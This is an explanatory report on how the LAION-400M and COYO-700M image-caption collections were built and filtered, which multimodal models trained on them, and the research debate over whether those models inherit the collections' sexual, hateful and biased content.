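# Do language models trained on web image-caption pairs inherit the problems of LAION-400M and COYO-700M?

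## How the collections were built and how a language model learns from them

LAION-400M and COYO-700M are public collections of image-caption pairs. An image-caption pair is a web image and the text stored beside it in the page's code. LAION, a volunteer-run nonprofit, published LAION-400M in August 2021 with 413 million pairs. The South Korean company Kakao Brain released COYO-700M in 2022 with 747 million. Programs gathered the pairs from the open web. The captions were not written for machine learning, and nobody read them all after they were collected. The collections include captions unrelated to their images, many duplicate images, and sexual, hateful and sometimes illegal material.

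Researchers have trained multimodal language models on both collections. These models take images as well as text and answer in text, so they can describe a photograph or answer a question about a chart. In this report, a model inherits a problem when a fault in its training data causes a measurable fault in the model. The cause is hard to establish. For example, a model may describe street scenes badly because its training captions were bad, or because it shrinks every image to 224 pixels a side and the street signs become illegible. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of what the model trained on and how the training works.

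### Common Crawl and alt text

Both collections come from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies part of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl fetched 2.7 billion pages in its February and March 2021 crawl, which falls within the period both collections cover. The scale has not changed much since then, with 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl by Common Crawl's count.

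The crawler gives priority to addresses near the well-linked core of the web and skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to keep out, so a crawl is a somewhat skewed sample of the web even before any filtering. Each crawl comes in several formats, including WARC files, which hold the full pages, and WAT files, which hold only metadata, including links and image tags. A program can process the WAT files much faster.

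The captions are alt text, the HTML text meant to describe an image to people who cannot see it. Screen readers speak it aloud, and search engines also use it. W3C's *alt techniques*, a draft guide from the organisation that maintains web standards, recommends a short description that serves as an "appropriate functional replacement for the image". This differs slightly from a caption. For example, the correct alt text for a magnifying-glass icon is "Search", which helps a blind visitor, but a model would learn very little about magnifying glasses from it.

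WebAIM (2019), an accessibility organisation, tested a million home pages and found that 33.6% of the 36.7 million images on them had no alt text. Neither collection could include images like those. Of the images that did have alt text, 16.8% had text that was questionable or repetitive, such as the word "image", a file name, or a copy of the sentence next to it. Home pages are not the whole web, but one in six seems a reasonable first guess at the share of alt text that was poor before filtering.

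### The LAION-400M pipeline

Volunteers' computers did most of the work. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how each machine took a WAT file, picked out every image tag with alt text, and downloaded the image from its original address. The web pages date from 2014 to 2021. The fastest setup used a hundred processor cores to download images and one consumer graphics card to score the results, and it added as many as 25 million pairs a day.

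The simple filters dropped any pair whose alt text had fewer than five characters or whose image file was smaller than 5 KB. "Image" and "blank" have exactly five characters, so both pass the length rule. The program also dropped repeats, which it found by joining each image's address and alt text into one string and checking whether that string had appeared before. During the crawl it checked with a Bloom filter, a compact and approximate record of everything seen so far, and the team ran another pass over the finished list. Both the address and the alt text have to match, so if a hundred shops host the same product photo at a hundred addresses with the same caption, all hundred pairs stay in. Schuhmann concedes "a certain degree of duplication".

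The next filter used CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that had itself learned from web captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP to compute the similarity between each image and its alt text, and dropped every pair below 0.3. To set this threshold, the team tried several values and had people inspect the pairs that remained. Thresholds of 0.28 and 0.29 also looked acceptable in many cases, but the team chose the stricter 0.3.

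CLIP also produced the NSFW tags ("not safe for work", meaning sexual or otherwise unsafe). The program compared each image with a list of category words, some harmless, like "selfie" and "landscape", and some sexual. If the two closest words were both sexual, the image was tagged "NSFW". If only one was sexual, the tag was "UNSURE", and if neither was, it was "UNLIKELY".

Tagged pairs stayed in the collection unless a later step removed them. Those steps targeted content that was likely to be illegal. The program dropped tagged pairs whose text had words related to children or teenagers. It also dropped images that CLIP placed close to categories for under-aged people, and repeated the procedure with animal categories. Ordinary pornography stayed in with its tag, and *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) leaves it to users to filter it out.

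LAION checked its NSFW tags on 3,456 samples. Annotators considered 12 of the images NSFW, and the tagger had caught 4 of them. It had also wrongly flagged 73 others. Twelve images are too few for a precise estimate, but a user who filtered by the tag would probably have kept a fair amount of NSFW content.

LAION released a 50 GB table of image addresses, captions, sizes, similarity scores and tags. For copyright reasons, the table contains no images, so anyone training on the collection has to download them. Because links stop working over time, two teams that both report training on LAION-400M may have trained on noticeably different sets of images.

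### The COYO-700M pipeline

The *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* describes how Byeon, Park and colleagues at Kakao Brain filtered their data. They started with about 10 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, gathered between October 2020 and August 2021, and kept roughly one in thirteen.

The COYO-700M team removed image files under 5 KB, images with a side shorter than 200 pixels, and images more than three times as long as they were wide. Two classifiers, OpenNSFW2 and GantMan/NSFW, each gave every image an NSFW score, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely the image is to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. The team removed any image that scored above 0.5 on either classifier. They also removed copies of images from well-known research datasets such as ImageNet and MS-COCO, so that common tests would not include images a model had already seen in training.

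COYO-700M's text rules are much stricter than LAION's. A caption had to be in English, contain a noun, and have between 3 and 256 words. The filters removed any text that appeared more than ten times in the collection, such as "image for" and "picture of". They also used three lists of profanities to remove captions with sexual or obscene words. These lists cannot catch insults in polite vocabulary, and they do not filter out images whose captions are clean.

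Some clutter still gets through. The card's example of how the pipeline tidies spaces is a caption that comes out as "Load image into Gallery viewer, valentine's day roses", in which the first five words are a button label from a web shop.

To remove duplicates, the team computed a perceptual hash, or pHash, for each image. This is a short code based on the image's coarse pattern of light and dark, so a resized or recompressed copy usually gets the same code as the original. When several pairs had the same pHash and the same text, the pipeline kept only one. If eight shops host the same product photo with the same caption, one pair is left. The pipeline could drop all the pairs from the hundred shops in the example above, because it also removed texts that appeared more than ten times. If each shop used a different caption, all hundred pairs would stay, as they would in LAION-400M.

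Kakao Brain also computed CLIP similarities, with two versions of the model, but it only recorded them next to each pair for users to apply as they like and removed no pairs for low scores. LAION did remove mismatched captions, so COYO-700M probably contains more of them. LAION-400M probably contains more pornography for its size, because LAION only labelled sexual images while Kakao Brain removed them. Neither pipeline has a step for private information. Kakao Brain's card still refers readers to a paper "to be released soon" for bias, social impact and known limitations.

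### The contrastive loss

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors that other networks can use. The usual way to train one on image-caption pairs is contrastive pre-training, which trains it together with a text encoder so that true pairs get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), made the method popular. They trained the two encoders to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million pairs.

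Take a batch of N pairs. It has N correct combinations of image and caption and N² − N wrong ones. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The temperature τ sets how much a small gap in similarity counts, and CLIP's training started it at 0.07. The same formula with the roles swapped scores each caption against all the images, and the full loss is the average of the two directions. *TeMo* (2026) proposes a separate temperature for every combination, but it too starts from this two-way average as the standard objective.

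The next example is a batch of three image-caption pairs. Two use captions from Kakao Brain's card, the one about Valentine's roses and "A Pomsky dog sitting and smiling in field of orange flowers". The third is a made-up pair, a photo of a different dog with the alt text "Spring sale now on at our Leeds store". The similarities are also made up, as multiples of 0.07 to keep the arithmetic simple.

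| Image | Pomsky caption | Roses caption | Sale caption | Probability of own caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomsky | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 94% | 0.07 |
| Roses | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 94% | 0.07 |
| Other dog | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 11% | 2.17 |

For the Pomsky photo, dividing by 0.07 gives 5, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 7.4, so the right caption gets 148.4 out of 158.5, or 94%. The other dog's numbers are 4, 1 and 2, so its own caption gets 7.4 out of 64.7, or 11%. The caption-to-image losses are 0.33, 0.04 and 1.10. Across both directions, the six losses average 0.63, and the sale pair accounts for 87% of their total.

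Training adjusts the weights to lower that average, so the worst-fitting pair has the largest effect. In this batch, the adjustment moves the encoding of the other dog's image closer to that of the spring sale caption and further from that of the only caption that describes a dog. The change is tiny and later batches may well undo it, but this is the basic way a bad caption affects an encoder.

LAION's filter would have removed the sale pair if the CLIP model LAION used had also scored it at 0.14. Kakao Brain's filter would have kept it because the text is in English, long enough, clean and rare.

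Accurate captions would not fully solve the problem, because the loss would still push the other dog's image away from the Pomsky text. *Data Efficient Language-supervised Zero-shot Recognition with Optimal Transport Distillation* (2021) attributes this to the loss's assumption that an image's only match in the batch is its own caption, which makes the labels noisy. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, and so about 1.07 billion combinations treated as wrong, quite a few of which must have been good descriptions. Researchers still train this way on these data. For example, *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) pre-trains CLIP-style models on LAION-400M with batches of about 28,000 and τ at 0.07.

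### Three routes into a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, and computes probabilities for the next token. A multimodal model does the same with a longer input. *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image encoder such as CLIP converts pixels into vectors, which alternate with text vectors in a single input sequence. Image-caption pairs can affect the result at three points.

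A language model can inherit the collections' problems through its image encoder, without ever training on an image-caption pair. A team trains the image encoder and a text encoder contrastively, sets the text encoder aside, and attaches the image encoder to a language model that learned from text alone. The language model doesn't receive the captions, but they have already shaped which images the encoder places close together and which details its vectors keep. If captions hardly ever mention how many chairs are in a room, the contrastive loss does little to make the encoder represent the number, and the language model will have trouble counting them however good its arithmetic is.

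Some recent encoders train on the images in these collections without the captions. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026), for example, used an existing encoder, MetaCLIP, to sort the images into two million clusters, then trained a new encoder to match each image to its ten nearest cluster centres. A mismatched caption in COYO-700M therefore cannot directly affect the new encoder. But MetaCLIP learned which images are alike from web images and their captions, so captions still influence the new encoder indirectly, through the clusters.

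Developers also use image-caption pairs to train the connector, the small network that translates the image encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an openly documented model, the connector joins the vectors of four neighbouring image patches and passes them through two layers. The developers first trained the connector alone, on 558,000 pairs. It is too small to store many facts about the world, so a bad caption at this stage can mainly distort the translation, placing the vectors for one kind of image near the words for another.

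The most direct way for a language model to learn from the captions is to predict them token by token, given the image vectors. For each token, the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained Microsoft's Kosmos-1 this way in *Language Is Not All You Need*, counting only text in the loss. With the roses from COYO-700M, the text to predict would begin "Load image into Gallery viewer". Training adjusts the language model's weights to predict the caption's actual words, so it makes this button label more likely after product photos.

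Teams often combine several of these routes. The Kosmos-1 team took its image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and froze all but the last layer. It used a resampler to reduce the number of image vectors, and trained the language model from scratch on text, image-caption pairs and web pages containing images. The encoder was therefore trained on OpenAI's unreleased pairs, while the pairs used to train the language model were public. If Kosmos-1 showed a skewed association, it would be hard to tell which set of pairs it came from.

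### Models whose papers name the collections

Kosmos-1 is the clearest early example of a language model trained on both collections. Huang and colleagues list four sources for its image-caption pairs: LAION-400M, COYO-700M, the English part of the larger LAION-5B (about 2 billion pairs) and Conceptual Captions, a Google collection. These pairs supplied 0.5 million of the 1.2 million tokens in each training step, as many as plain text did.

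Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe a different approach. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 uses 85 million images from eight sources, including COYO-700M. The model's developers describe COYO-700M's captions as brief and incomplete. They selected images to balance the concepts in them, again using MetaCLIP, and replaced the web captions with English and Chinese ones written by a captioning model, a step called recaptioning. They then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on the result. The encoder they started from, RICE-ViT, had itself been pre-trained on LAION-2B, COYO-700M and SAM1B, according to *Region-based Cluster Discrimination for Visual Representation Learning* (2025).

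*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (May 2026) starts from the image-trained version of its predecessor, reuses the 85 million pairs unchanged, and adopts OneVision-Encoder, so it draws on the two collections at more than one point.

| Model | Material from the collections | What it trained | Text or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-1, 2023 (Huang and colleagues) | LAION-400M and COYO-700M, with other web pairs | Language model, resampler, last layer of the encoder | Original web captions |
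| Libra-1, 2024 (Xu and colleagues) | 50 million pairs from COYO-700M and CC12M | Vision system and its links to the language model | Captions from the model BLIP-2 |
| RICE-ViT, 2025 | COYO-700M, with LAION-2B and SAM1B | Image encoder | Cluster labels |
| *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, 2025 | COYO-700M, as one of eight sources for 85 million images | All parts together | Captions from a model |
| *OneVision-Encoder*, 2026 | 250 million images from LAION-400M, 400 million from COYO-700M | Image encoder | Cluster labels |
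| *LLaVA-OneVision-2*, 2026 | The same 85 million pairs, plus OneVision-Encoder | All parts together | Captions from a model |

Of these, only Kosmos-1 learned to predict the original alt text; the others kept the images but replaced the text. Datasets show the same trend. *LAION-BVD* (2026), which introduces a large video collection, lists LAION-400M and COYO-700M as alt-text collections, but lists its own 300 million captioned frames and a collection called COYO-300M as having generated captions. For a current model, the worry about inheritance has shifted somewhat from the content of the web captions to which images are included and what the captioning or clustering model had already learned. The worry remains, since about 650 million of OneVision-Encoder's 694 million images come from the two collections.

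The table covers only models whose developers published their sources, and there is no reason to think they are typical. Some open research uses other material. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), for example, trained on pairs from MetaCLIP's collection and from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* criticizes the strongest models for being proprietary, with neither their training data nor their code public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the training data behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes LAION-400M or COYO-700M. OpenAI also never released the 400 million pairs used to train its earlier model CLIP, and volunteers built LAION-400M as a public substitute.

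### Four things a model could inherit

"Inheriting the problems" of a collection can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

A model could learn from these captions to describe pictures poorly, by giving vague answers, leaving out most of the scene, or writing like a shop listing. LAION's annotators counted only 3 bad captions among their 3,456 samples, while COYO-700M's captions were judged brief and incomplete. These findings concern different collections, but even apart from that they conflict less than they seem to, because a caption can match a picture and still leave out most of it. "Dog" matches a photo of a dog on the roof of a flooded house. It would pass a check for bad captions and still teach a model to overlook the flood. Next-word training on alt text passes this fault on most directly. Recaptioning should reduce it, but would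 introduce any mistakes the captioning model makes.

Skewed associations can arise even from accurate captions, because they come from co-occurrence, meaning how often two things, such as a word and a kind of person, appear in the same pair. Suppose that nine in ten pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men. Even if every caption is true and every pair clears a similarity cut of 0.3, the encoder will still place the word nearer to men than to women. Writing new captions may not help either, because the pictures stay the same. When a pre-trained model's social bias carries over into a model built on it, researchers call this bias transfer.

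A model can also memorise individual items, so that it can reproduce a caption word for word or name a private person from a photo. It can recite a caption only if it had next-word training on captions, because the other two routes do not put the caption's wording into the language model. An encoder might still retain enough to recognise a particular image. Memorisation should depend a good deal on how often the item appeared in training. Kosmos-1 was trained on 6,144 pairs in each of 300,000 steps, or about 1.8 billion pairs, drawn from collections totalling about 3.1 billion. If the sampling was even, that is less than one pass through the data, so a pair with no duplicates was unlikely to be memorised. A picture listed under a thousand web addresses would have appeared about a thousand times as often.

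Unlike the other problems, knowledge of harmful content is not always a fault. A model that has learned from pornography or hate symbols can recognise them, which is useful for content moderation. LAION's NSFW tags worked, to the extent that they did, because CLIP had learned what pornography looks like. This knowledge becomes a fault when the model uses it inappropriately, for instance by describing an ordinary photo of a woman in sexual terms, or when it helps someone find abusive material. A test that only measures whether a model can recognise such images cannot distinguish a useful moderation tool from a faulty model.

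## Four answers to the question

Researchers disagree about whether models inherit the faults of web image-caption pairs, partly because they have different faults in mind. One researcher may worry about racist associations and another about file names in captions, so they can study the same collection and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Four answers cover most of the debate. LAION also argues for publishing data openly, but that argument concerns how to share data, not what models learn from it.

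### Models inherit the faults, and curating first is easier than cleaning up

Within months of LAION-400M's release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in it. In *Multimodal datasets*, they argue that models inherit such problems from their training data, and suggest thinking of a large model, in the simplest case, as a compressed version of that data. On that view, whoever decides what goes into the data also decides what goes into the model, and a popular model then spreads it to millions of users.

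*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP has 151 million parameters (adjustable weights), about one for every three pairs in LAION-400M. A model that size cannot store most of the pairs, so the compression mainly keeps whatever recurs across many of them. The premise is therefore more convincing for stereotypes than for single pictures, although the 2021 paper points out that large networks can memorise some items that appear only once in the training data.

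Birhane and her co-authors do not expect automatic filters to solve the problem, because the filters were also trained on web data. In 2021 they gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's threshold of 0.3 would drop the accurate caption and keep the other. With Barack Obama's official portrait, a true caption scored below the threshold and a conspiracy theory about his birthplace scored above it. The researchers wrote these captions to trigger errors, so the examples show that such errors are easy to produce, but not how often they happen on real web pages.

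They also argue that growth makes the data worse, but this doesn't follow automatically. If LAION added a billion pairs of the same quality, the number of harmful pairs would rise but their share would not. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a somewhat higher rate of hateful captions in LAION's 2-billion-pair English collection than in LAION-400M, and offers two possible reasons. LAION may have drawn more heavily on the poorer parts of Common Crawl to reach that size. It also lowered its similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, but any effect of that would come from looser filtering rather than size.

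*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) extends the claim from datasets to models, arguing that training on the larger dataset makes a model more likely to match Black faces with the word "criminal". The 2024 paper reports the same result for larger models but the opposite for smaller ones. It also concedes that a different choice of labels or model could easily flip the results. The position is therefore more qualified than "more data makes models more racist", and it puts more emphasis on how hard the problem is to avoid in general.

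Birhane and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that filtering a dataset carefully would cost far more than collecting it. LAION told donors that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs, whereas careful filtering needs separate checks on the image, the text and the two together. They point to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. In December 2019 its curators recommended removing most of its 2,832 categories for people, but other teams, including some at Google, kept using the unfiltered version. ImageNet has fewer than 15 million images, and LAION-400M has at least 27 times as many pairs.

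Checking a dataset also requires people to look at the material. The 2021 team reported nausea and headaches, and worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images. Companies with plenty of computing power could do more of this checking, but the 2024 paper accuses them of treating a dataset's size as an advantage when they train models and then as an obstacle to checking the data. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs and used 10,000 images for the bias test in its paper.

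Some of the critics' objections to the collection would hold even if every model trained on it behaved perfectly. The people in the pictures did not agree to be included, and some of the pictures record crimes against them.

### Scale outweighs noise

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Google took the opposite approach in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. Careful curation had kept earlier caption collections to around ten million pairs. The team followed the recipe for one of these, Conceptual Captions, but dropped most of the cleaning steps and collected 1.8 billion pairs. They trained ALIGN, a contrastive model much like CLIP, on these pairs and concluded that the size of the collection "can make up for its noise".

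Suppose, for example, that 70% of dog photos have captions about dogs and the other 30% have captions from random other pages. In a set of ten photos, one stray caption with the word "sale" makes up a tenth of the text. In a set of a thousand, about 700 captions mention dogs, and if 2% of all captions on the web contain "sale", only about 6 of the 300 stray ones will. The other stray captions pull the encoder in hundreds of different directions, and none of them has much effect overall. A mismatched pair can therefore dominate the loss in one small batch and still make almost no difference by the end of training.

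The argument assumes that the errors are unrelated to what is in the picture. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If 300 of 1,000 photos of Latina women have pornographic captions, those captions all support the same association, and a million more photos from the same source will only strengthen it.

Birhane and colleagues criticize the claim, which they call "scale beats noise". They object to treating everything wrong with alt text as noise that correct captions elsewhere will average out, and to treating careful curation as merely a burden. The first objection is strong for slurs and stereotypes but much weaker for file names and button labels.

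Jia and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They warn that harmful alt text could reinforce harms, and that developers may need to balance the data to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Their claim is about accuracy in tasks such as classifying images and matching them with text. They also removed pornographic images and any caption shared by more than ten images. Kakao Brain's rules for COYO-700M are very similar, including the minimum image side of 200 pixels. COYO-700M doesn't use LAION's CLIP filter, so it relies more heavily than LAION-400M on noise cancelling out.

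A newer argument for scale is that larger datasets contain more examples of rare things. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models at Google DeepMind on up to 100 billion pairs without filtering for quality. A dish or festival that appears in one pair in ten million would turn up about 41 times in LAION-400M and 10,000 times in 100 billion pairs. They argue that quality filters remove too much of this material, particularly from outside the West. This is plausible, since a filter like CLIP is likely to give low scores to things that were rare in its training data. *No Filter* (2024) makes a similar argument against keeping only English captions, as COYO-700M does.

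Even the DeepMind team removed harmful images and personal information, so their argument is against quality filters, not safety filters. They also report that scaling to 100 billion pairs did not change the associations they measured between gender and occupation, as one would expect if those associations are a bias in the data rather than random noise.

### LAION's separate case for open data

LAION relies partly on the argument from scale, but it also makes a separate argument for openness. When announcing Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its largest collection, LAION-5B, LAION (2024) argued that a research collection should reflect the variety of the web, and that if it is public, anyone can check it, report faults and help fix them. Outsiders cannot do this with closed data or reproduce the research based on it. The NSFW tags in LAION-400M fit the same approach, since they let users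 decide what to leave out.

Re-LAION-5B is LAION's main example. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION withdrew the collection and obtained lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints of known files, from child-protection organisations. It compared these with hashes of its own images and removed the matches without anyone opening the files. People who still have the old version can delete every entry that is missing from Re-LAION-5B. Because LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, the difference between the versions is not a guide to the illegal images.

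This was a real repair, and outsiders could not have repaired a secret collection. But it came only after people had downloaded and used the data, it depends on everyone with an old copy cleaning it, and it doesn't change models already trained on the old version. LAION also admits that current filters alone cannot reliably keep CSAM out of web-scale data.

The case for openness could be right whether or not models inherit the datasets' problems, and LAION's critics accept much of it. The 2021 paper praises LAION for letting outsiders see the kind of data that large companies keep hidden, and Birhane and colleagues wrote in 2024 that independent audits require open access. The disagreement is mostly about timing. LAION published first and fixed problems later, while its critics wanted more cleaning first, or at least a licence limited to non-commercial research. The order hardly matters for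 clumsy captions, but it matters a great deal for images of abuse, because every copy can do harm before the dataset is fixed.

### Later training decides what a model does

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model before people use it, training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. If fine-tuning determines how the model behaves, faults in the original web pairs may not matter much.

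Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about text models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested whether bias carried over from pre-training causes harm in a model's later tasks. They point out that although a biased pre-trained model often becomes a biased finished model, the two biases can have a common cause. Suppose a model learns from the web that nurses are usually "she", and a developer then fine-tunes it on online biographies in which nurses are also usually "she". The finished model would have learned the stereotype from the biographies anyway, so cleaning the web data would achieve little. The developer would do better to work on the biographies.

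They tested only two classification tasks, both in English, and do not claim that pre-training is harmless. Rebalancing the fine-tuning data had little effect on pre-trained models. They suspect that if people across the web use "gay" as an insult, a model will keep treating the word as negative even when it never appears in the fine-tuning data.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) conclude from their experiments in *From Global to Local* that a CLIP image encoder's original bias is "largely irrelevant" to the finished model's bias. In the models they consider, training changes only the connector, while the weights of the encoder and the language model stay fixed. The connector has to produce vectors that the language model can already use. They argue that with enough training it will produce much the same vectors whichever encoder is used, and that similar vectors lead to similar biases.

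The argument fits some models better than others. The language model in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 did not stay frozen, because later training updated all the parts together. Kosmos-1's language model learned from the web captions directly, so they could affect it without passing through the encoder. The reasoning also has a gap, because convergence removes differences between encoders but could leave in place a stereotype that all of them learned from similar web data.

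The later data may not be clean either. Ramos and colleagues took some of the pairs they used to train the connector from LAION. They also mention earlier work on vision models in which pre-training bias persisted when the fine-tuning data was scarce or itself biased. The position is most convincing for a developer with plenty of carefully chosen data for the later stage.

An older doubt is whether later training removes what a model has learned or only makes it less likely to show. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) asks whether language models can ever fully "forget" toxic text. Further training made the models it studied less likely to produce such text unprompted, but some prompts could still bring it out, and a test with ordinary questions could miss this.

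### Some harmful data should stay

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) share this doubt in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They cite evidence that safety training bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text rather than removing them. They argue that if developers cannot remove this knowledge, they should make it distinct enough to control. The team worked with text, and by "toxic" they mean roughly what an automatic classifier would call rude or hateful.

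One part of the case is that a model trained on few insults will be worse at spotting them. The team cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text had this effect. The other part concerns the geometry of a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Researchers often find that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of these activations. Because a network has more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap.

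Write vᵢ for the direction of concept i, as a vector of length 1. Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j.

The score is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the most entangled concept must score at least √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]. For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. Concepts need not overlap equally. The team expects concepts that are rare in the training data to overlap more, and a small experiment with artificial data supported this.

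The overlap matters because developers can steer a model by shifting its activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. If the toxic direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model may get worse at discussing illness. With an overlap of 0.4, that shift is only 4 units. If more toxic training text produces a more separate direction, developers can suppress toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities.

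Only developers who steer their models benefit from the toxic training text. Without steering, a model trained on more toxic text generally produces more of it, so anyone who uses the raw model is worse off. The team also found that adding more toxic text stopped helping past a certain point. Their main experiments used text models with about a billion parameters. Extending the idea to image encoders is a guess, but a reasonable one because LAION used CLIP to tag pornography.

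No benefit could justify keeping CSAM, which is illegal to possess in most countries. Even when the material is legal, better control over a model does not help the people in the pictures. Birhane and colleagues ask how many images of rape it is acceptable to give a model so that it can "understand" the world, and the geometry of activations is irrelevant to that question.

### Five factual disagreements

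Evidence cannot settle who should bear the costs of these collections, but it can help with five other questions.

1. How much harmful material do the collections contain? Critics tend to cite counts, and LAION cites shares. Both can be accurate, since one pair in a million would still be about 413 pairs in LAION-400M. For illegal images the count is what matters, while the share says more about what a model is likely to learn.

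2. Do bad captions cancel out? The answer should depend on the kind of error. Random mismatches have a good chance of cancelling, and errors that keep pairing the same words with the same people do not. It is less clear what happens to captions that are true but leave out most of the picture.

3. Do associations in the data reach the image encoder? Hardly anyone denies that CLIP models have social biases, and Ramos and colleagues take it as their starting point. The open question is how closely these biases follow co-occurrence in the training pairs, and whether they grow with the size of the collection.

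4. Do those associations reach the language model? This is where Ramos and colleagues disagree most sharply with Birhane and her co-authors. The answer may differ between a model that only borrows a frozen encoder and one that has learned to write web captions itself.

5. What does removal cost? Wang and colleagues expect filters to remove rare and non-Western material, and Li and colleagues expect them to make a model harder to steer. The critics of LAION see a danger here too. The 2023 audit, which recommends filtering both images and text, warns that careless filters can erase the languages and identities of marginalised people.

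## How much sexual, hateful, illegal and private material the collections contain

LAION's annotators checked 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M and judged 12 of the images (0.35%) NSFW. If the sample was random, the full collection of 414 million pairs has about 1.4 million such images, with a 95% interval of about 740,000 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on only 12 images judged NSFW.

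LAION's tagger caught 4 of the 12 sexual images. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. It flagged 77 images in all, so 95% of its flags were false alarms. Across the full collection, deleting every flagged pair would remove about 9.2 million pairs. Roughly 480,000 of those would be sexual, and another 960,000 sexual images would stay in.

In the sample, the tagger missed twice as many NSFW images as it caught, and it also raised many false alarms. Schuhmann describes the tagging as conservative, meaning that it accepts false alarms in order to miss less. He also argues that NSFW images make up less than 1% of the collection, too few for the tagger's mistakes to matter. But these images are spread unevenly over the vocabulary of the captions. His argument would be fairly reasonable if they were spread evenly.

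### Pornography around particular words

LAION released LAION-400M with a search page, and in September 2021 Birhane and colleagues searched it for ordinary words. "Big", "Nigerian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned images from pornographic websites, and some of the results showed rape. The search page ran on CLIP, which might have pushed these images to the top, so the team also counted captions directly.

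They took every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina". They then checked whether the caption or the image's web address contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common obscenity. The last three columns give LAION's tags for the matching pairs.

| Word | Captions | With a listed term | UNLIKELY | UNSURE | NSFW |
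|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

For "Desi", LAION's tagger rated 79% of the matching pairs as unlikely to be NSFW. Either the tagger missed a lot of pornography or the list of terms matched a lot of harmless material, and probably both happened. A shop's "adult nun costume" would match the list, as would a hot-pink sari. If the search also counted parts of words, "photo" and "hotel" would match because they contain "hot", and "photo" is common in image addresses. The team did not run a neutral word such as "teacher" for comparison, so there is no way to estimate and subtract the harmless matches. The researchers call for more sophisticated methods than string matching.

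The same table allows a stricter count. LAION's tagger checks only the image and the list checks only the text, so a pair that both flag is more likely to be sexual. Counting UNSURE and NSFW as flags, both flag 17.6% of the "Latina" pairs, 7.1% of the "Desi" pairs and 6.8% of the "Nun" pairs. In LAION's sample, the tagger flagged only 2.2% of images, whatever their text, so the "Latina" share is eight times as high. That gap doesn't depend on the word "hot" alone, but the comparison is rough because Schuhmann doesn't say whether the 2.2% includes UNSURE.

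These results are consistent with LAION's figure of less than 1%, because the matching pairs for all three words come to about 25,000, or 0.006% of the collection. Pornography can still make up a large part of what the collection has on one group of women. A model learns what "Latina" looks like mainly from the 37,769 pairs that contain the word, so the share of pornography among those pairs matters more to what the model inherits than the share in the whole collection.

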